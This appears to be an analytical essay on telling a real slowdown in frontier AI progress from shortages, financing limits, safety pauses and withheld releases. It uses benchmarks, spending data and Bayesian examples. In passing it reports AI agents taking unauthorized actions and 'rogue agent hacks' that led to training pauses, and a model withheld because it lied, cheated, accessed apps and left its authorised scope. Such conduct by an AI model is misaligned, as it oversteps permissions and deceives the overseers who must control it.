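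| Lack of finance | Flat first at companies that need outside money | Cut first by weak borrowers | Widen early | Fall as buyers drop out | Grows at first | Fewer large models |
| Pause or withheld release | Flat in public, then a jump | Little change | Little change | Little change | Shifts to rivals | Gaps, usually with a stated reason |
| Tests at their ceiling | Flat near the maximum, rising on harder tests | Rises | Little change | Stay high | Grows | Regular |

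### When the methods run out

Leading developers use similar methods, so a technical stall should affect all of them, including those with plenty of chips and cash. Capital spending and revenue would keep rising for a while, and companies would keep releasing products. The Government Office for Science expects that even in a significant slowdown, developers could gain capability by finding new ways to integrate AI systems and turn them into products.

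The autumn of 2026 does not fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, scored about 57 on the overall index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Within three months, models from three companies had passed that score. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

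Costs fell too. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol also scored 57, at $1.01 per task compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. Falling costs are weaker evidence against a stall, because developers could keep making the same capability cheaper for some time after the best models stopped improving.

### Shortages of chips, memory and power

A shortage of computing power limits the largest training runs most, so smaller and more efficient models should keep improving. Chip prices should rise as buyers compete for the limited supply, whereas in a technical stall they should eventually fall.

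Memory chips became scarce in late 2025, as manufacturers moved production to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Such a shortage can raise capex while slowing the growth of computing power. In a hypothetical example, memory makes up 20% of a server's cost and its price doubles. Each server then costs 20% more, so an 80% larger budget buys only 50% more servers (1.8 / 1.2).

A shortage of power, unlike a shortage of chips, can lower the price of new chips even while computing power remains scarce. A new data centre needs a grid connection, which can take several years in crowded regions, and a company without the power to run more chips has reason to order fewer. The hourly price of renting a chip that is already running is a better guide to scarcity because it rises in both kinds of shortage. ServerNews lists land, electricity and equipment among the things that determine how far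 companies can meet demand for AI computing.

Developers short of chips can also use less computing power for each answer. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, says the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium between 4 March and 7 April 2026. It does not establish that a shortage was the reason. Tests run at a model's highest setting would miss such a change, so a product could get worse for customers while its benchmark scores held steady.

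OpenAI's November prices suggest that it did not face a worsening shortage. It charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, and in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* it promises better results from fewer tokens. Competition could also explain the lower price, since Gemini 4 Carbon was already cheaper than GPT-6 Astra.

### A squeeze on finance

A credit squeeze should hit financially weaker companies first, so it helps to compare developers that can pay for their own chips with those that depend on investors. If Google's models kept improving while OpenAI's and Anthropic's did not, lack of money would be a likely cause. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both ahead of Google on Artificial Analysis's index.

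Within one week in late October and early November, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google disclosed plans to raise more than $131 billion. Microsoft was selling $25 billion of bonds at interest rates between 4.85% and 6.35%, and Oracle planned to raise $20 billion, half of it by selling shares. ServerNews nevertheless judged that sources of finance were starting to become scarce. Credit ratings had fallen at many companies, and OpenAI had reduced the amount it was raising.

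OpenAI was still seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Raising less money would affect its models only if the company then cancelled computing capacity, and that capacity might not have been due for another year or more. The autumn's wider credit spreads therefore could not explain a flat score in the same quarter.

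### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately slowed some of their work in 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, or pretraining, the long first stage where it learns from huge amounts of data.

| When | Company | What it stopped | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run | Safety incident | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
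| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Safety incidents | Paused for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Safety incident | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Did not keep to its authorised tasks well enough | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Higher standard of security and alignment | Start moved to January 2027 |
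| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Safety measures had to keep up | Still paused on 30 November |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of the company's August pause. Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026; Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

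Unlike the earlier pauses, Anthropic's November delay was not prompted by an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a halt to AI development but argues for slowing down enough to navigate it safely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a pause on general releases. Recent launches do not rule out such a pause, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

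These pauses were too short to show up in public scores. At 14 ECI points a year, scores rise about half a point in two weeks and about 1.6 points in six weeks, both less than the standard error of a leading model's score, which is about 2 points. Rivals also kept releasing models, so the frontier could advance without the company that had paused.

Moving the start of training from November to January will also take time to affect public releases. If the model takes about ten months from the start of training to release, as GPT-4 did, it would come out in November 2027 instead of September, so the delay would not explain flat public scores next spring. A change in staffing could have an earlier effect. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from its reinforcement learning,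 pretraining and inference teams, and is now moving over 100 more. A commenter quoted under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argues that this makes the slowdown more than a delay.

### A pause or an excuse

A company with a disappointing new model would have a motive to call the delay a safety measure. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start in January. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

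But Anthropic had told investors about a delay before it told the public. In its October stock-market filing, it said it had postponed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month for security reasons, according to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month*. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay, and accepts that the schedule really changed because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The filing is good evidence that pretraining was delayed, but weaker evidence that security was the reason.

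GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. OpenAI held it back partly because it did not stay within its authorised scope reliably enough. This was a safety problem, but an agent that ignores the limits of its task is also a less capable assistant. If OpenAI had been unable to fix the fault, the delay would have been partly a technical stall. Instead, it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, which scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index.

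A safety pause can be evidence of rapid progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave AI's faster progress since the summer as a reason to slow down. A company whose models had stopped improving would have less need to pause, though it could still use safety as an excuse.

Pauses would be harder to tell from a technical stall if a law imposed them on every developer, because scores would grow more slowly at all companies at once, as they would if current methods were reaching their limits. Amodei wants companies to wait before they use a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and he proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If one research loop takes four months and depends on the newest model, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by about 11%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers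 could keep working with the previous model.

### When the public sees older models

Suppose that companies release each model L months after it reaches a given level of capability. A constant L makes public scores late but does not change their pace. If L itself changes,

public pace = internal pace × (1 − change in L per month).

For example, if companies lengthen the delay L from three months to nine over half a year, L grows by one month per month and public scores stay flat. Internal capability could meanwhile rise by 7 ECI points, at 14 points a year. If the companies then cut L back to three months over the next quarter, it shrinks by two months per month, and public scores rise at three times the internal pace. An outsider would see a stall followed by a sharp acceleration, although the internal pace never changed.

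According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has written that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. At the usual pace, four months of progress is almost 5 points, more than the gap OpenAI's pauses could have caused. Restricted access leaves less of a gap, because outside testers can publish results for models the public can't use, as METR did with Claude Mythos Preview. Charts should therefore show both when evaluators tested a model and when customers could buy it.

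The tests can also introduce distortions, such as METR's 16-hour ceiling or a jump in scores when a test changes version. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53 on version 4.3 of its index in September and about 57 on version 5.0.1 in November. Joining the two series would show a gain of about 4 points for a model that had not changed.

### Counting one decision once

Several indicators can move for the same reason. Suppose that rising capex, bond sales and chip orders are each twice as likely under rapid progress as under a stall. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8:1, which would raise the probability of rapid progress from 50% to 89%. But if all three follow from one decision to spend more, the combined ratio is still about 2:1, and the probability should rise only to about 67%.

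The correct rule for two readings, A and B, is

ratio for A and B = ratio for A × ratio for B given A.

Suppose a company has an 80% chance of deciding to spend more under rapid progress and a 40% chance in a stall. Its bond sales rise 95% of the time if it decides to spend more and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The probability of rising bond sales is then 77% under rapid progress and 41% in a stall, a ratio of 1.9. But once we know the company has decided to spend more, the probability is 95% in both cases, so the bond sales give no further evidence about AI progress.

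The overlap is usually partial because lenders make decisions too. If lenders were less willing to lend in a stall, bond sales might follow the decision 95% of the time under rapid progress but 80% of the time in a stall. The bond sales would then multiply the likelihood ratio by about 1.2, bringing it to 2.4.

Circular deals cause the same problem. ServerNews reports that Broadcom lent Anthropic $42 billion for infrastructure, including Broadcom's own chips. One agreement can therefore show up both as debt and as chip orders.

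### A quarter with mixed readings

An example with invented numbers shows how to combine such evidence. In the second quarter of 2027, an observer sees four groups of readings:

- **Public scores.** No model takes the lead on the ECI, and the best models remain at about 40% on its hardest tests, so a ceiling is not the cause.
- **Spending.** Capex forecasts, bond sales and chip orders all rise. Hyperscalers' spreads widen slightly after the bond sales, which the extra supply can explain.
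- **Demand.** AI revenue grows more slowly, and it becomes cheaper to rent a chip. Both would happen if customers used less AI than expected.
- **Inside access.** Outside evaluators at a leading company report that its unreleased models are improving at the old pace.

The record bond sales make a credit squeeze unlikely, so the example leaves it out. The next table gives the observer's starting beliefs and the probability of each group of readings under each remaining explanation.

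| | Rapid, models released | Rapid, models withheld | Shortage of chips or power | Technical stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 55% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Public scores | 15% | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| Spending | 80% | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Demand | 15% | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Inside access | 70% | 70% | 20% | 10% |

For each explanation, the observer multiplies the starting belief by the probability of seeing the first group if that explanation is true. A technical stall gets 20% × 75% = 15%, and the four products add up to 37.25%. Dividing 15% by that total gives a new belief in a stall of about 40%. The observer repeats this for each group, with the following rounded results.

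| Belief after adding | Rapid, models released | Rapid, models withheld | Shortage of chips or power | Technical stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores | 22% | 24% | 13% | 40% |
| Spending | 28% | 31% | 15% | 26% |
| Demand | 18% | 34% | 3% | 45% |
| Inside access | 31% | 57% | 2% | 11% |

Falling rental prices almost rule out a shortage, but a technical stall and withheld models remain serious possibilities. Before the evaluators' report, the observer put the probability of a stall at 45%. It would have been 17% if the observer had treated the three spending readings as separate pieces of evidence.

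That report changes the answer more than anything else, so its reliability is crucial. For example, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of the company. If such a report would appear 60% of the time under rapid progress and 30% of the time otherwise, the final probability of a technical stall would be 29% instead of 11%.

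The next release could settle much of the remaining doubt. If a company had withheld better models for six months, its next public model should score about 7 ECI points higher than its last one. After a technical stall, the two would have almost the same score.
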